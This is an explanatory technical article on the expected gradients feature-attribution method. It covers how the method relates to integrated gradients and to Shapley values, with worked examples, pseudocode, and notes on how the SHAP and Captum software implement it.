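# Expected gradients: feature attribution averaged over a distribution of baselines

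## Integrated gradients and the problem of choosing one baseline

Expected gradients is a method for explaining a machine learning model's output on one particular input by giving each part of the input a number for its share in that output. It grew out of integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed for neural networks in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). Integrated gradients compares the input with a single reference input, the baseline. Its results depend heavily on the baseline, and nobody has found a general rule for choosing it. Expected gradients therefore draws many baselines at random and averages the results.

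Integrated gradients and expected gradients are both feature attribution methods, which assign a number, called an attribution, to each feature. A feature is one number in the model's input, such as the brightness of a pixel or a patient's blood sugar. A large positive attribution means that the feature pushed the output up, and a large negative one means that it pushed the output down. An attribution near zero is supposed to mean that the feature had little influence.

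Sundararajan and colleagues justify using a baseline by appealing to how people assign blame. When people name a cause, they compare what happened with a situation in which the cause was absent, usually without mentioning it. Most models cannot run with a feature missing. For example, a network that takes 10,000 pixels needs 10,000 numbers. The baseline is therefore a complete input whose values represent the absence of the features.

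### Why the gradient at the input is not enough

A natural first attempt at attributing a network's prediction to its input features is to multiply each feature's value by the gradient with respect to that feature. The partial derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$ measures how fast the model's output $f$ changes when feature $i$ changes slightly and the others stay fixed. In a linear model these derivatives are the coefficients, and practitioners have long multiplied coefficients by feature values to see what drives a prediction.

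But a network's slope varies with its input. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-feature example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is $z$ for positive $z$ and 0 otherwise. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 for larger $x$. At $x = 2$ the output is 1 but the slope is 0, so an attribution based on that slope assigns 0 to the model's only feature.

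This flattening is known as saturation, and it is common in real networks. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) plots the output of a standard image classifier, Inception V4, on blends ranging from a baseline image to a photograph. The output for the correct class rose while the photograph was still faint, then levelled off before the photograph was complete. The gradient at the complete photograph therefore misses nearly all of the change.

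### The formula

Integrated gradients collects slopes along the whole way from the baseline to the input. Write $x$ for the input and $x'$ for the baseline. The attribution of feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

The expression $x' + \alpha(x-x')$ is a point on the straight line from the baseline, at $\alpha = 0$, to the input, at $\alpha = 1$. For images, the values in between give a picture that fades in. The derivative is the slope for feature $i$ at that point. Since $\alpha$ runs over an interval of length 1, the integral is the average slope along the line. The factor in front is the distance that feature $i$ travels, so the attribution is the average slope times that distance.

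In the saturated example with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average slope is 1/2. Multiplying this by the distance, 2, gives the expected attribution of 1, which is the full change in the output.

The same bookkeeping works with many features, and the result is a property called completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') = f(x) - f(x').$$

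Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give a short proof that the attributions sum to $f(x) - f(x')$. Let $g(\alpha)$ be the output at the point $\alpha$ of the line from $x'$ to $x$. By the chain rule, $g'(\alpha)$ is the sum over all features of slope times $(x_i - x'_i)$. Integrating $g'$ from 0 to 1 gives $g(1) - g(0) = f(x) - f(x')$, and integrating the sum term by term gives the attributions. The function must be differentiable almost everywhere, as ReLU networks are.

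Completeness also serves as a check on the computation. Software approximates the integral with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to come within 5% of the integral. They recommend comparing the sum of the attributions with $f(x) - f(x')$ and adding points if the two don't match.

However, completeness doesn't help choose a baseline, because it holds for all of them. The other theoretical results have the same gap. Any smooth path from baseline to input would satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues choose the straight line because it is the only path that always gives equal attributions to two features that are interchangeable in the model and have equal values in both the input and the baseline. This symmetry argument justifies the choice of path once a baseline is given.

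### One input, two baselines

A model with two features is enough to show how much depends on the starting point. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ and take the input $(3, 1)$, where the output is 3. The slope for $x_1$ is $x_2$, and the slope for $x_2$ is $x_1$. (Multiplying the slopes at the input by the feature values would give 3 and 3, a total of 6 for an output of 3.)

Start with the baseline $(0, 0)$. The line runs through the points $(3\alpha, \alpha)$, so

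$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = 3\int_0^1 \alpha\,d\alpha = 1.5, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = 1\int_0^1 3\alpha\,d\alpha = 1.5 .$$

The sum is 3, and $f(3,1) - f(0,0) = 3 - 0 = 3$.

Now take the baseline $(2, 2)$. To reach the input, $x_1$ rises by 1 and $x_2$ falls by 1, so the line runs through $(2+\alpha,\, 2-\alpha)$ and

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = 1\int_0^1 (2-\alpha)\,d\alpha = 1.5, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = -1\int_0^1 (2+\alpha)\,d\alpha = -2.5 .$$

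The sum is $-1$, and $f(3,1) - f(2,2) = 3 - 4 = -1$.

The model and the input are the same in both calculations, yet the contribution of $x_2$ changes from 1.5 to $-2.5$. Both results are correct. The value $x_2 = 1$ is an increase from the baseline $(0,0)$ and helps raise the output from 0 to 3, but it is a decrease from $(2,2)$ and helps lower the output from 4 to 3. The attribution of $x_1$ is 1.5 both times only by coincidence. Starting from $(2,2)$, $x_1$ changes by a third as much, but the average slope along the path is three times as steep.

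On real networks, the choice of baseline can change which attribution method scores higher. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) scored integrated gradients on 500 ImageNet photographs using a test of how faithfully an attribution map reflects the model, where higher is better. Integrated gradients scored 0.156 with an all-zero baseline, 0.272 with a mean-colour image and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. Guided IG, a rival method that takes a bent path, scored clearly higher than integrated gradients with the zero baseline (0.254) but slightly lower with the blurred one (0.288).

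The size of the effect also varies with the model. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tests a modified version of the method on two image networks. Fixed constant colours gave much the same results as black on both. A baseline of uniform noise reduced the overlap between the attribution map and the object by 31% on one network, but gave the best overlap of any baseline on the other.

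### Features that equal their baseline value

If a feature has the same value in the input and in the baseline, the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is zero, and so is the attribution, however steep the slope. In the running example, the baseline $(3, 0)$ gives $x_1$ an attribution of 0 and $x_2$ an attribution of 3, even though the output is proportional to $x_1$. Completeness makes this worse in a way, because the attributions must still sum to 3, so $x_2$ receives the credit that $x_1$ cannot.

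The usual baseline for image models is a black image, so black pixels get little or no attribution. Sturmfels and colleagues show a correctly classified photograph of a killer whale whose attribution map leaves out the black parts of the whale. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of a black camera, whose dark pixels very probably helped the model to recognise it. The problem is easier to see in medical images. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) discusses photographs of skin lesions, where black is strongly associated with melanoma. A black baseline nearly matches the colour of a dark lesion, so the lesion gets almost no attribution.

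Changing the baseline's colour only moves the problem, since a white baseline gives white pixels zero attribution. The problem also occurs outside images. Sturmfels and colleagues imagine a health model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. An all-zero baseline gives a blood sugar reading of 0 zero attribution, even though a patient with that reading would be dead.

Integrated gradients should give zero attribution to a feature that equals its baseline value, because the baseline is supposed to represent absence and absent features should get no credit. But the baseline value is also an ordinary input value. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) traces this problem to the requirement that a baseline lie in the model's input space, which leaves no way to distinguish a missing pixel from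 a black one. A zero attribution under a black baseline can therefore mean that the model ignores the pixel, or just that the pixel is black.

### The 2017 advice

Sundararajan and colleagues' main recommendation for choosing a baseline is to check that the model's score there is near zero. If $f(x') \approx 0$, then by completeness the attributions add up to roughly $f(x)$, so one can read them as a division of the output itself, without mentioning the baseline.

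"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" points out that a zero score is not enough to make a good baseline. Someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" is zero, but attributions measured from that image would carry traces of the altered microscope. The paper therefore also recommends that the baseline convey a complete absence of signal. It suggests the black image for object recognition and the all-zero embedding for text (an embedding is the list of numbers that represents a word inside the model). The zero embedding corresponds to no actual word, but the paper justifies it by noting that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings.

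How far do these two conditions narrow the choice? The score condition is a single equation, and a model with many features has a great many inputs that satisfy it. In the running example $x_1 x_2 = 0$ holds everywhere on both axes:

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| (3, 0) | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 3 | 0 |
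| (0, 5) | 0 | 9 | −6 |

All four baselines pass the check perfectly, every row of attributions sums to 3, and the sign of $x_2$ still flips.

A near-zero score may also reflect how the network is built more than a lack of information in the input. Ancona and colleagues note that a network without additive bias terms, and with nonlinearities that pass through the origin, outputs exactly zero on an all-zero input, whatever it has learned. Networks with biases often output values close to zero on the same input. They call the zero baseline "reasonable, although arbitrary".

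The choice of baseline then depends mostly on absence of signal, and the 2017 paper acknowledges that black is not the only image that qualifies. An image of random noise also contains no objects, and the paper's reason for preferring black is that it may give cleaner pictures of edges. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) adds that black and noise images both pass the score check but are unlike anything the model normally sees, so comparing an input with either may be irrelevant. Intuition is less helpful outside images and text. For a weather or climate model, *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) lists a climatological mean that varies by day, a reference forecast and another member of the same forecast ensemble as possible "null" states, depending on the aim of the explanation.

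The two conditions can also conflict. In *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, Cui and Fan (2026) fed a black image to DETR, a network that finds objects and draws boxes around them, and it still produced boxes and class scores. A black image is as good a candidate for absence as any, but there is no reason for the box coordinates to be near zero. Cui and Fan conclude that the score condition is mistaken and that the input alone should determine the baseline. This goes a little too far, because completeness holds whatever the score at the baseline is. A nonzero score only means that the user must report a difference between two outputs. But Cui and Fan also let the user pick any baseline that suits the purpose, and so concede that no rule can settle the choice.

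Replacing "near zero" with "neutral", a word that Sundararajan and colleagues also use, still leaves many possible baselines. With 1,000 classes the two hardly differ, since an even split gives each class 0.001. With two classes the neutral score is 0.5, whereas a score near zero for "melanoma" is a confident prediction of no melanoma. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, favor neutrality and look for baselines on the decision boundary, the set of inputs to which a two-class model gives equal probabilities. If the model's output is continuous, the line between any two inputs that it classifies differently must cross this boundary, so there are many such baselines. On synthetic data, Morasso and colleagues compared two of them for the same input. The one nearest to the input gave only positive attributions, and a distant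 one gave a mixture of positive and negative. They recommend the nearest, which adds a criterion beyond neutrality.

A single baseline is usually chosen by convention, and any feature whose value equals the baseline gets zero attribution. Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, note that any constant baseline makes its own value unimportant by definition. They instead average attributions over baselines drawn from a dataset, so that no one value is always the reference.

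## How expected gradients is defined and computed

Expected gradients averages over baselines drawn from a probability distribution over complete inputs, called the baseline distribution $Q$. In *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, $Q$ is the distribution of the training data, so each baseline is an example from the dataset.

### The formula in three lines

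Write $q(x')$ for the probability density of the baseline $x'$ under $Q$. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{EG}_i(x) &= \int \mathrm{IG}_i(x, x')\, q(x')\, dx' \\
&= \int \left( (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha \right) q(x')\, dx' \\
&= \mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{x' \sim Q,\; \alpha \sim U(0,1)} \left[ (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \right].
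\end{aligned}$$

The first line defines expected gradients as the average of integrated gradients over $Q$, and the second substitutes the formula for integrated gradients. The third line rewrites this as a single expected value. If $\alpha$ is uniform on $[0, 1]$, its density is 1, so integrating a function of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 gives the function's mean. The factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ doesn't depend on $\alpha$, so it can move inside the integral. The result is a mean over $\alpha$ inside a mean over $x'$, which equals a single mean over independent pairs $(x', \alpha)$.

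The third line makes the method practical. Computing the second line directly with 1,000 baselines and 50 points on each path would take 50,000 gradients to explain one prediction. Because the third line is a mean, it can be estimated from any number of random draws of a pair $(x', \alpha)$, with one gradient per draw. When Erion and colleagues compared expected gradients with integrated gradients on ImageNet photographs, they used 200 points for each method. For integrated gradients, they placed all 200 on the path from a black image, while for expected gradients they spread them over paths from randomly drawn photographs.

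If $Q$ is a finite set of equally likely baselines, the first line is an ordinary average. In the running example, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(3, 1)$, integrated gradients gives $(1.5, 1.5)$ from the baseline $(0, 0)$ and $(1.5, -2.5)$ from $(2, 2)$. With both baselines equally likely,

$$\mathrm{EG}(3, 1) = \tfrac12 (1.5,\ 1.5) + \tfrac12 (1.5,\ -2.5) = (1.5,\ -0.5).$$

Someone who sees only the $-0.5$ for $x_2$ can't tell that it comes from two large numbers of opposite sign.

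### What the attributions add up to

Integrated gradients satisfies completeness for each baseline separately: the attributions sum to $f(x) - f(x')$. Averaging both sides over $Q$ gives

$$\sum_i \mathrm{EG}_i(x) = f(x) - \mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{x' \sim Q}\big[f(x')\big].$$

In the example, the outputs at the two baselines are 0 and 4, with a mean of 2. The output at the input is 3, so the attributions should sum to $3 - 2 = 1$. Their sum is $1.5 - 0.5 = 1$, as required.

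Expected gradients explains why a model's output for a given sample differs from its mean output over the baselines, and the attributions sum to that difference. If a model predicts a 12% risk for a patient and the mean prediction over the baselines is 10%, the attributions sum to 2 percentage points. Erion and colleagues state this correctly in their methods section, but in their main text they write that the attributions sum to the output for the given sample, which is true only when the mean output over the baselines is zero.

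If the output for an input equals the mean output over the baselines, its attributions therefore sum to zero, but the individual attributions needn't be zero. In the running example, the input $(1, 2)$ has an output of 2, which is also the mean over the baselines. Integrated gradients gives $(1, 1)$ from $(0, 0)$ and $(-2, 0)$ from $(2, 2)$. Expected gradients averages these to get $(-0.5, 0.5)$, which sums to zero.

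Averaging also helps with features that equal their baseline value. In this example, $x_2 = 2$ matches the baseline $(2, 2)$ and gets zero attribution from it, but it still gets attribution from the other baseline. A feature is certain to get zero only if its value is the same in the input and in every baseline that $Q$ can produce, as when a pixel is black in the explained image and in the whole dataset.

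### Averaging attributions is not averaging baselines

It would be cheaper to average the baselines first and run integrated gradients once. The mean of $(0, 0)$ and $(2, 2)$ is $(1, 1)$. On the line from there to $(3, 1)$, $x_1$ rises by 2 while $x_2$ stays at 1, so

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = 2 \int_0^1 1 \, d\alpha = 2, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = 0 .$$

The result is $(2, 0)$, where expected gradients gave $(1.5, -0.5)$. The attributions from integrated gradients with the mean baseline sum to $f(3,1) - f(1,1) = 2$, while those from expected gradients sum to the output minus the mean output, which is 1. These totals differ because the output at the mean input is 1 and the mean output is 2.

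For a linear model $f(x) = w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_p x_p + c$, averaging attributions over baselines gives the same result as using the mean baseline. The model's slopes are the same everywhere, so integrated gradients gives feature $i$ the attribution $w_i (x_i - x'_i)$. This expression is linear in $x'_i$, so averaging it over baselines replaces $x'_i$ with its mean.

With a curved model the baseline also affects the slopes along the path. For the product model, working out the integral for a general baseline gives

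$$\mathrm{IG}_1(x, x') = \tfrac12 (x_1 - x'_1)(x_2 + x'_2), \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2(x, x') = \tfrac12 (x_2 - x'_2)(x_1 + x'_1).$$

Both expressions contain the product $x'_1 x'_2$ with coefficient $-\tfrac12$. The mean of a product equals the product of the means plus the covariance, which measures how much two quantities vary together. So for each feature, expected gradients equals the attribution from the mean baseline minus half the covariance of $x'_1$ and $x'_2$. In the running example, the covariance is 1 and the attribution from the mean baseline is $(2, 0)$, so expected gradients gives $(1.5, -0.5)$.

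Other sets of baselines with the same mean give other results:

| Equally likely baselines | Covariance | IG from the mean baseline (1, 1) | EG | Sum of EG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) and (2, 2) | 1 | (2, 0) | (1.5, −0.5) | 1 |
| (0, 2) and (2, 0) | −1 | (2, 0) | (2.5, 0.5) | 3 |
| all four of these points | 0 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 |

In the last row the two methods agree, although the model isn't linear, because the features are uncorrelated across the baselines and the product model has no other curvature. For other models, the methods can disagree even with a single feature. For $f(x) = x^2$ at $x = 3$ with the baselines 0 and 2, expected gradients gives $(9 + 5)/2 = 7$, while using the mean baseline of 1 gives 8.

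A mean baseline may also be an impossible input. The health data that Erion and colleagues used has 35 variables, which become 118 features once each category of a categorical variable has its own column of zeros and ones. The mean of these columns describes a patient who belongs partly to every category. When expected gradients draws its baselines from the data, every path starts at a real patient, though points between two patients can still belong partly to more than one category.

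### Symmetry needs a symmetric distribution

Erion and colleagues list five properties that expected gradients shares with integrated gradients. Completeness is one. Three others carry over just as easily, because they hold for each baseline and averaging can't break them:

- Two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions, since they have the same gradients.
- A feature that the model ignores gets zero, since its slope is zero everywhere.
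- If a model is a weighted sum of two others, so are its attributions.

The fifth property, symmetry, is less straightforward. It requires that symmetric variables with identical values should get identical attributions. The paper argues that expected gradients satisfies this because integrated gradients preserves symmetry and "a symmetric function of symmetric functions will itself be symmetrical".

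But integrated gradients guarantees this only if the two features are also equal in the baseline. The paper's wording leaves out that condition, and without it the claim fails. Take the product model at $(1, 1)$ and let $Q$ always produce the baseline $(0, 0.5)$. The model treats its two features alike and they have the same value, yet the formulas above give

$$\mathrm{EG}_1 = \tfrac12 (1 - 0)(1 + 0.5) = 0.75, \qquad \mathrm{EG}_2 = \tfrac12 (1 - 0.5)(1 + 0) = 0.25 .$$

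The problem also occurs with multiple baselines and a linear model. For $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, each attribution is 1 minus the feature's mean over $Q$. If the means are 0 and 0.5, the attributions are 1 and 0.5.

Symmetry does hold whenever swapping the two features leaves $Q$ unchanged, even if individual baselines give the features different values. Suppose the baseline is equally likely to be $(0, 0.5)$ or $(0.5, 0)$. In the product model, the first gives attributions of $(0.75, 0.25)$ and the second gives $(0.25, 0.75)$, so both features average 0.5. In general, if the model is symmetric and the two features have equal values in the input, the first feature's attribution from any baseline equals the second feature's attribution from the swapped baseline. Since the two baselines are equally likely under $Q$, the features' average attributions are equal.

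Training data rarely meets this condition. In a set of centred handwritten digits, for instance, a pixel in the middle is often white and a pixel in the corner almost never is. If both are white in one image and the model simply adds them up, the corner pixel gets the larger attribution because white is further from its usual value. A user who wants to compare the image with the data may want this result, but it means that unequal attributions aren't evidence that the model treats two features differently.

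### The sampling algorithm

To estimate expected gradients for an input $x$ with $n$ draws:

1. Draw a baseline $x'$ at random from the background set, the finite sample of inputs that stands in for $Q$.
2. Draw a number $\alpha$ uniformly between 0 and 1.
3. Compute the point $z = x' + \alpha(x - x')$ on the line between them.
4. Compute the gradient of the model's output at $z$.
5. Multiply each entry of the gradient by the matching difference $x_i - x'_i$.
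6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 until there are $n$ results, and average them.

In pseudocode:

```
function expected_gradients(f, x, background, n):
    total = a zero for each feature
    repeat n times:
        b = random row of background       # the same row may come up again
        a = random number between 0 and 1
        z = b + a * (x - b)
        g = gradient of f at z
        total = total + (x - b) * g        # feature by feature
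    return total / n
```

All features share the same `a` within a draw, which keeps the point `z` on the straight line. A single backward pass through a network gives the slopes for all features, so the number of gradient computations doesn't grow with the number of features. A larger background set takes more memory, but the loop still runs $n$ times.

Suppose one draw for the running example gives the baseline $(2, 2)$ and $\alpha = 0.25$. The differences $x - x'$ are $(1, -1)$, so the point is $(2 + 0.25,\ 2 - 0.25) = (2.25, 1.75)$. The gradient $(x_2, x_1)$ at that point is $(1.75, 2.25)$. Multiplying each component by its difference gives $(1.75, -2.25)$.

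This is a rough estimate of $(1.5, -0.5)$. It doesn't satisfy completeness for its own baseline, because its entries sum to $-0.5$ and $f(3,1) - f(2,2) = -1$. If a second draw produces the baseline $(0, 0)$ and $\alpha = 0.6$, the point is $(1.8, 0.6)$, the gradient is $(0.6, 1.8)$ and the result is $(1.8, 1.8)$. The average of the two draws is $(1.775, -0.225)$, which is closer. With more draws, the average converges to the exact attributions, faster when the individual results vary less.

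### What the software does

Two widely used Python packages implement this algorithm under other names. SHAP calls it `GradientExplainer`. Captum, a library for PyTorch models, calls it `GradientShap` and describes it as based on the SHAP implementation. The R package innsight keeps the original name, as `ExpectedGradient`, and cites the 2021 journal version of the paper, in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

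| | `GradientExplainer` (June 2026) | `GradientShap` (November 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Default number of draws | 200 | 5 |
| Default noise on the input | none | none |
| Argument for a random seed | yes | no |
| Optional error information | a variance for each feature | a completeness gap for each draw |

SHAP's sampling loop follows the pseudocode closely, and e0hyl reproduces it with comments in *背景知识* ("Background knowledge"). For each draw, the loop picks a random row from the user-supplied background set and a uniform $\alpha$. It then multiplies each gradient by the difference between the input and the sampled row, and averages the products over all draws. It computes gradients in batches of 50 by default, and the batch size affects memory use and speed but not the estimate.

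The loop also has a setting called `local_smoothing`. If the user sets it above zero, each draw adds fresh Gaussian noise with that standard deviation to the input being explained. The idea comes from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an input to get cleaner maps. The noise changes what the software estimates, because the attributions then sum to the mean output over the noisy copies minus the mean output over the baselines. With the default of zero, the loop estimates plain expected gradients.

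`GradientExplainer` can also attribute a network's output to the inputs of an internal layer. SHAP's example does this for the seventh layer of an image classifier. The baselines and straight-line paths then lie in the space of that layer's inputs, so the paths differ from straight lines between two images.

SHAP had the same defaults in May 2024, and its *Release notes* (2026) list no change to them between version 0.44.0 (December 2023) and version 0.52.0 (May 2026). The package had reached version 0.54.1 by October 2026. Old scripts can break because, since version 0.45.0 (March 2024), SHAP returns the attributions for a model with one input and several outputs as a single array instead of a list.

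Captum follows the same steps, with one uniform coefficient for each draw. Its description starts by adding white noise to the input, but the noise has a standard deviation of 0.0 by default. The baselines can be an array of examples or a function that produces them. The documentation recommends supplying more than one baseline, and its example uses 20 arrays of random noise, so a user who copies it compares the input with noise rather than data. If the user switches off the multiplication by $x_i - x'_i$, Captum returns average slopes, which don't satisfy completeness.

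The default of five draws in `GradientShap` is too low for explaining individual predictions. In the running example, an estimate from five draws gives $x_2$ a positive attribution in about 30% of runs, although the exact value is $-0.5$. With 200 draws, this happens in fewer than one run in 1,000. `GradientShap` also has no seed argument, so users have to fix the random state of the underlying libraries to reproduce a result.

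Neither function reports a standard error, the usual measure of how far an estimate is likely to be from the exact value. `GradientExplainer` returns variances on request, but SHAP doesn't document how it computes them. At least in older versions of the code, each returned value is the variance of the individual draws divided by $\sqrt{n}$. The variance of an average of $n$ independent draws is the single-draw variance divided by $n$, so the returned value is too large by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, about 14 for 200 draws. If the installed version still works this way, dividing the returned value by $\sqrt{n}$ and taking the square root gives the standard error.

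Captum's optional error output is a different quantity, called the convergence delta. For each draw, it is the gap between the sum of that draw's attributions and $f(x) - f(x')$. In the draw worked by hand above, the sum was $-0.5$ and the difference in outputs was $-1$, so the gap was 0.5. The gap measures the error from using a single point on the path, not the error from using only a few baselines. For a linear model, every gap is zero, but the attributions still depend on which five baselines were drawn.

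Captum's `GradientShap` averages its draws using a component that can also return their variance, but `GradientShap` doesn't offer that option. A practical substitute in either package is to run the explanation several times with different random draws and see how much each attribution changes.

### Why one draw is enough during training

Erion and colleagues developed expected gradients for training models as well as explaining finished ones. They add a penalty on the attributions, which they call an attribution prior, to the loss that training minimises. One of their priors sums the absolute differences between the attributions of neighbouring pixels, which pushes an image model towards smooth attribution maps.

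Computing this penalty with integrated gradients is slow because each training step usually needs 20 to 300 gradients per example. The paper cites an experiment by Liu and Avci where training with integrated gradients took up to 30 times as long as ordinary training. With expected gradients, the user chooses the number of draws per example, $k$. In their image experiments, Erion and colleagues set $k = 1$, which adds one gradient call to each training step. They also avoided loading extra data by shifting the current batch by one position, so that each example's baseline was another example from the same batch.

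A single draw is a very poor estimate of one attribution. In the running example, one draw gives $x_2$ either a value between 0 and 3 or a value between $-3$ and $-2$, never one close to the exact value of $-0.5$. A user explaining one prediction can average only the draws for that prediction, and so needs many of them. Erion and colleagues use 100 draws per image to display attribution maps of their trained models, even though they trained the same models with one.

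During training, errors from individual draws partly cancel over thousands of steps, because each step changes the model's weights only slightly. The direction of each step is computed from a small batch of examples, so it is noisy even without a penalty. Erion and colleagues point out that even with $k = 1$, a training run makes tens of thousands of draws in each epoch (a full pass through the data).

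This argument is incomplete, though, because those draws are spread over tens of thousands of different examples. Each example gets only one draw per epoch, and the model has changed by its next draw. The penalty is also not a linear function of the attributions, so averaging noisy penalties doesn't give the penalty on the exact attributions. Suppose the penalty in the running example were the absolute value of the attribution of $x_2$. The exact attribution gives a penalty of 0.5. With one draw, the penalty averages 1.5 when the baseline is $(0, 0)$ and 2.5 when it is $(2, 2)$, so its mean is 2. Training with $k = 1$ therefore also penalises attributions for varying between draws, which a penalty on the exact attributions would not do.

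The case for $k = 1$ is mainly empirical. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the model trained this way had visibly smoother attribution maps than the ordinary model and more than twice its accuracy on very noisy images, but accuracy on clean images fell from 93% to 85%. In other experiments, the paper uses 10 draws for a model that predicts how leukaemia cells respond to drugs, and 100 for a model of patient survival whose whole training set consisted of 100 patients.

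The choice of $k$ may also explain conflicting reports about the method's speed. Rieger and colleagues, who proposed a competing penalty based on another attribution method, reported that they couldn't include expected gradients in one comparison because it was too slow and needed too much memory. Erion and colleagues repeated the experiment, on photographs of skin lesions, and found that expected gradients trained faster than the competing method and about as fast as a penalty on plain gradients. They suspect Rieger and colleagues may have set $k$ too high. Erion and colleagues timed training of the full network, whereas Rieger and colleagues had frozen most of its layers and computed part of the work in advance.

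## How expected gradients relates to Shapley values

The Python package SHAP is named after Shapley values, and its documentation lists "Estimated SHAP values" as the output of `GradientExplainer`, the function that computes expected gradients. Lloyd Shapley published Shapley values in 1953 as a way of dividing a total among the people who produced it. As the number of samples grows, expected gradients converges to exactly the Shapley values for some models, including the running example, but to something else for most neural networks.

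### The Shapley value of a game

A game, in Shapley's sense, has $n$ players and a function $v$ that assigns every group of players $S$ a number $v(S)$, the amount the group can earn without the others. When player $i$ joins $S$, the group's earnings change by $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$. This change is the player's marginal contribution to $S$, and it usually depends on who is already in the group. For example, a player who makes only left gloves adds nothing until a maker of right gloves has joined.

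Shapley's solution is to let the players arrive one at a time in a random order, and to pay each player their average marginal contribution over all $n!$ orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all players and $|S|$ is the number of players in $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the players in $S$ arrive before $i$. The players in $S$ can arrive in $|S|!$ orders, and the players after $i$ can arrive in $(n-|S|-1)!$ orders. In each order of all the players, the contributions add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, so the Shapley values do too.

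### From a prediction to a game

To apply this to a model, treat the features as players and the model's output as the earnings. The model still needs a value for every feature, so the game has to specify what an absent feature looks like. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, take the present features from the explained input $x$ and the absent ones from a baseline $x'$:

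$$v(S) = f\big(x_S,\ x'_{N \setminus S}\big).$$

They call the Shapley values of this game baseline Shapley. If the baseline is a random draw from $Q$, the game uses the mean output instead:

$$v(S) = \mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{x' \sim Q}\Big[f\big(x_S,\ x'_{N \setminus S}\big)\Big].$$

Sundararajan and Najmi call this version random-baseline Shapley, and it gives the marginal Shapley values. Conditional Shapley values use a different game, in which absent features are drawn from their distribution given the present ones. A Shapley value is a weighted sum of the $v(S)$, so computing it from the averaged game gives the same result as averaging the baseline Shapley values. Marginal Shapley values are therefore an average over baselines, like expected gradients.

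For $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at $(3, 1)$, with $(0,0)$ and $(2,2)$ as equally likely baselines, the game is small enough to write out:

| Present features | Output with baseline (0, 0) | Output with baseline (2, 2) | $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 · 0 = 0 | 2 · 2 = 4 | 2 |
| $x_1$ | 3 · 0 = 0 | 3 · 2 = 6 | 3 |
| $x_2$ | 0 · 1 = 0 | 2 · 1 = 2 | 1 |
| both | 3 · 1 = 3 | 3 · 1 = 3 | 3 |

If $x_1$ is added first, it contributes $3 - 2 = 1$ and $x_2$ then contributes $3 - 3 = 0$. If $x_2$ is added first, it contributes $1 - 2 = -1$ and $x_1$ then contributes $3 - 1 = 2$. The averages are $1.5$ for $x_1$ and $-0.5$ for $x_2$. These are exactly the values that expected gradients gives, although this calculation used no gradients and no points between the baselines and the input.

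### Owen's formula

The reason for the match lies in a formula that the game theorist Guillermo Owen published in 1972, and which Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026), in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, use as the basis of a sampling method. Give each player a random arrival time between 0 and 1 instead of a place in a random order. Sorting the times produces every order with equal probability, so nothing has changed. But if player $i$ arrives at time $t$, each of the others is already there with probability $t$, independently of the rest. The Shapley value is therefore

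$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 e_i(t)\,dt,$$

where $e_i(t)$ is the expected marginal contribution of $i$ to a group that each other player has joined with probability $t$. A group of $s$ players has probability $t^s(1-t)^{n-1-s}$, and integrating that over $t$ gives back the fraction in Shapley's formula.

Owen derived this from a function he called the multilinear extension of a game. It takes $n$ probabilities, one per player, and gives the expected earnings of a group that each player joins with their own probability. The quantity $e_i(t)$ is the slope of this function in the direction of player $i$ when all the probabilities equal $t$. So the Shapley value, like integrated gradients, adds up slopes along a diagonal line. At the point $t$, Owen's formula sets each of the other features to its full input value with probability $t$ and otherwise leaves it at the baseline, whereas integrated gradients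 moves every feature a fraction $t$ of the way from its baseline value to its input value.

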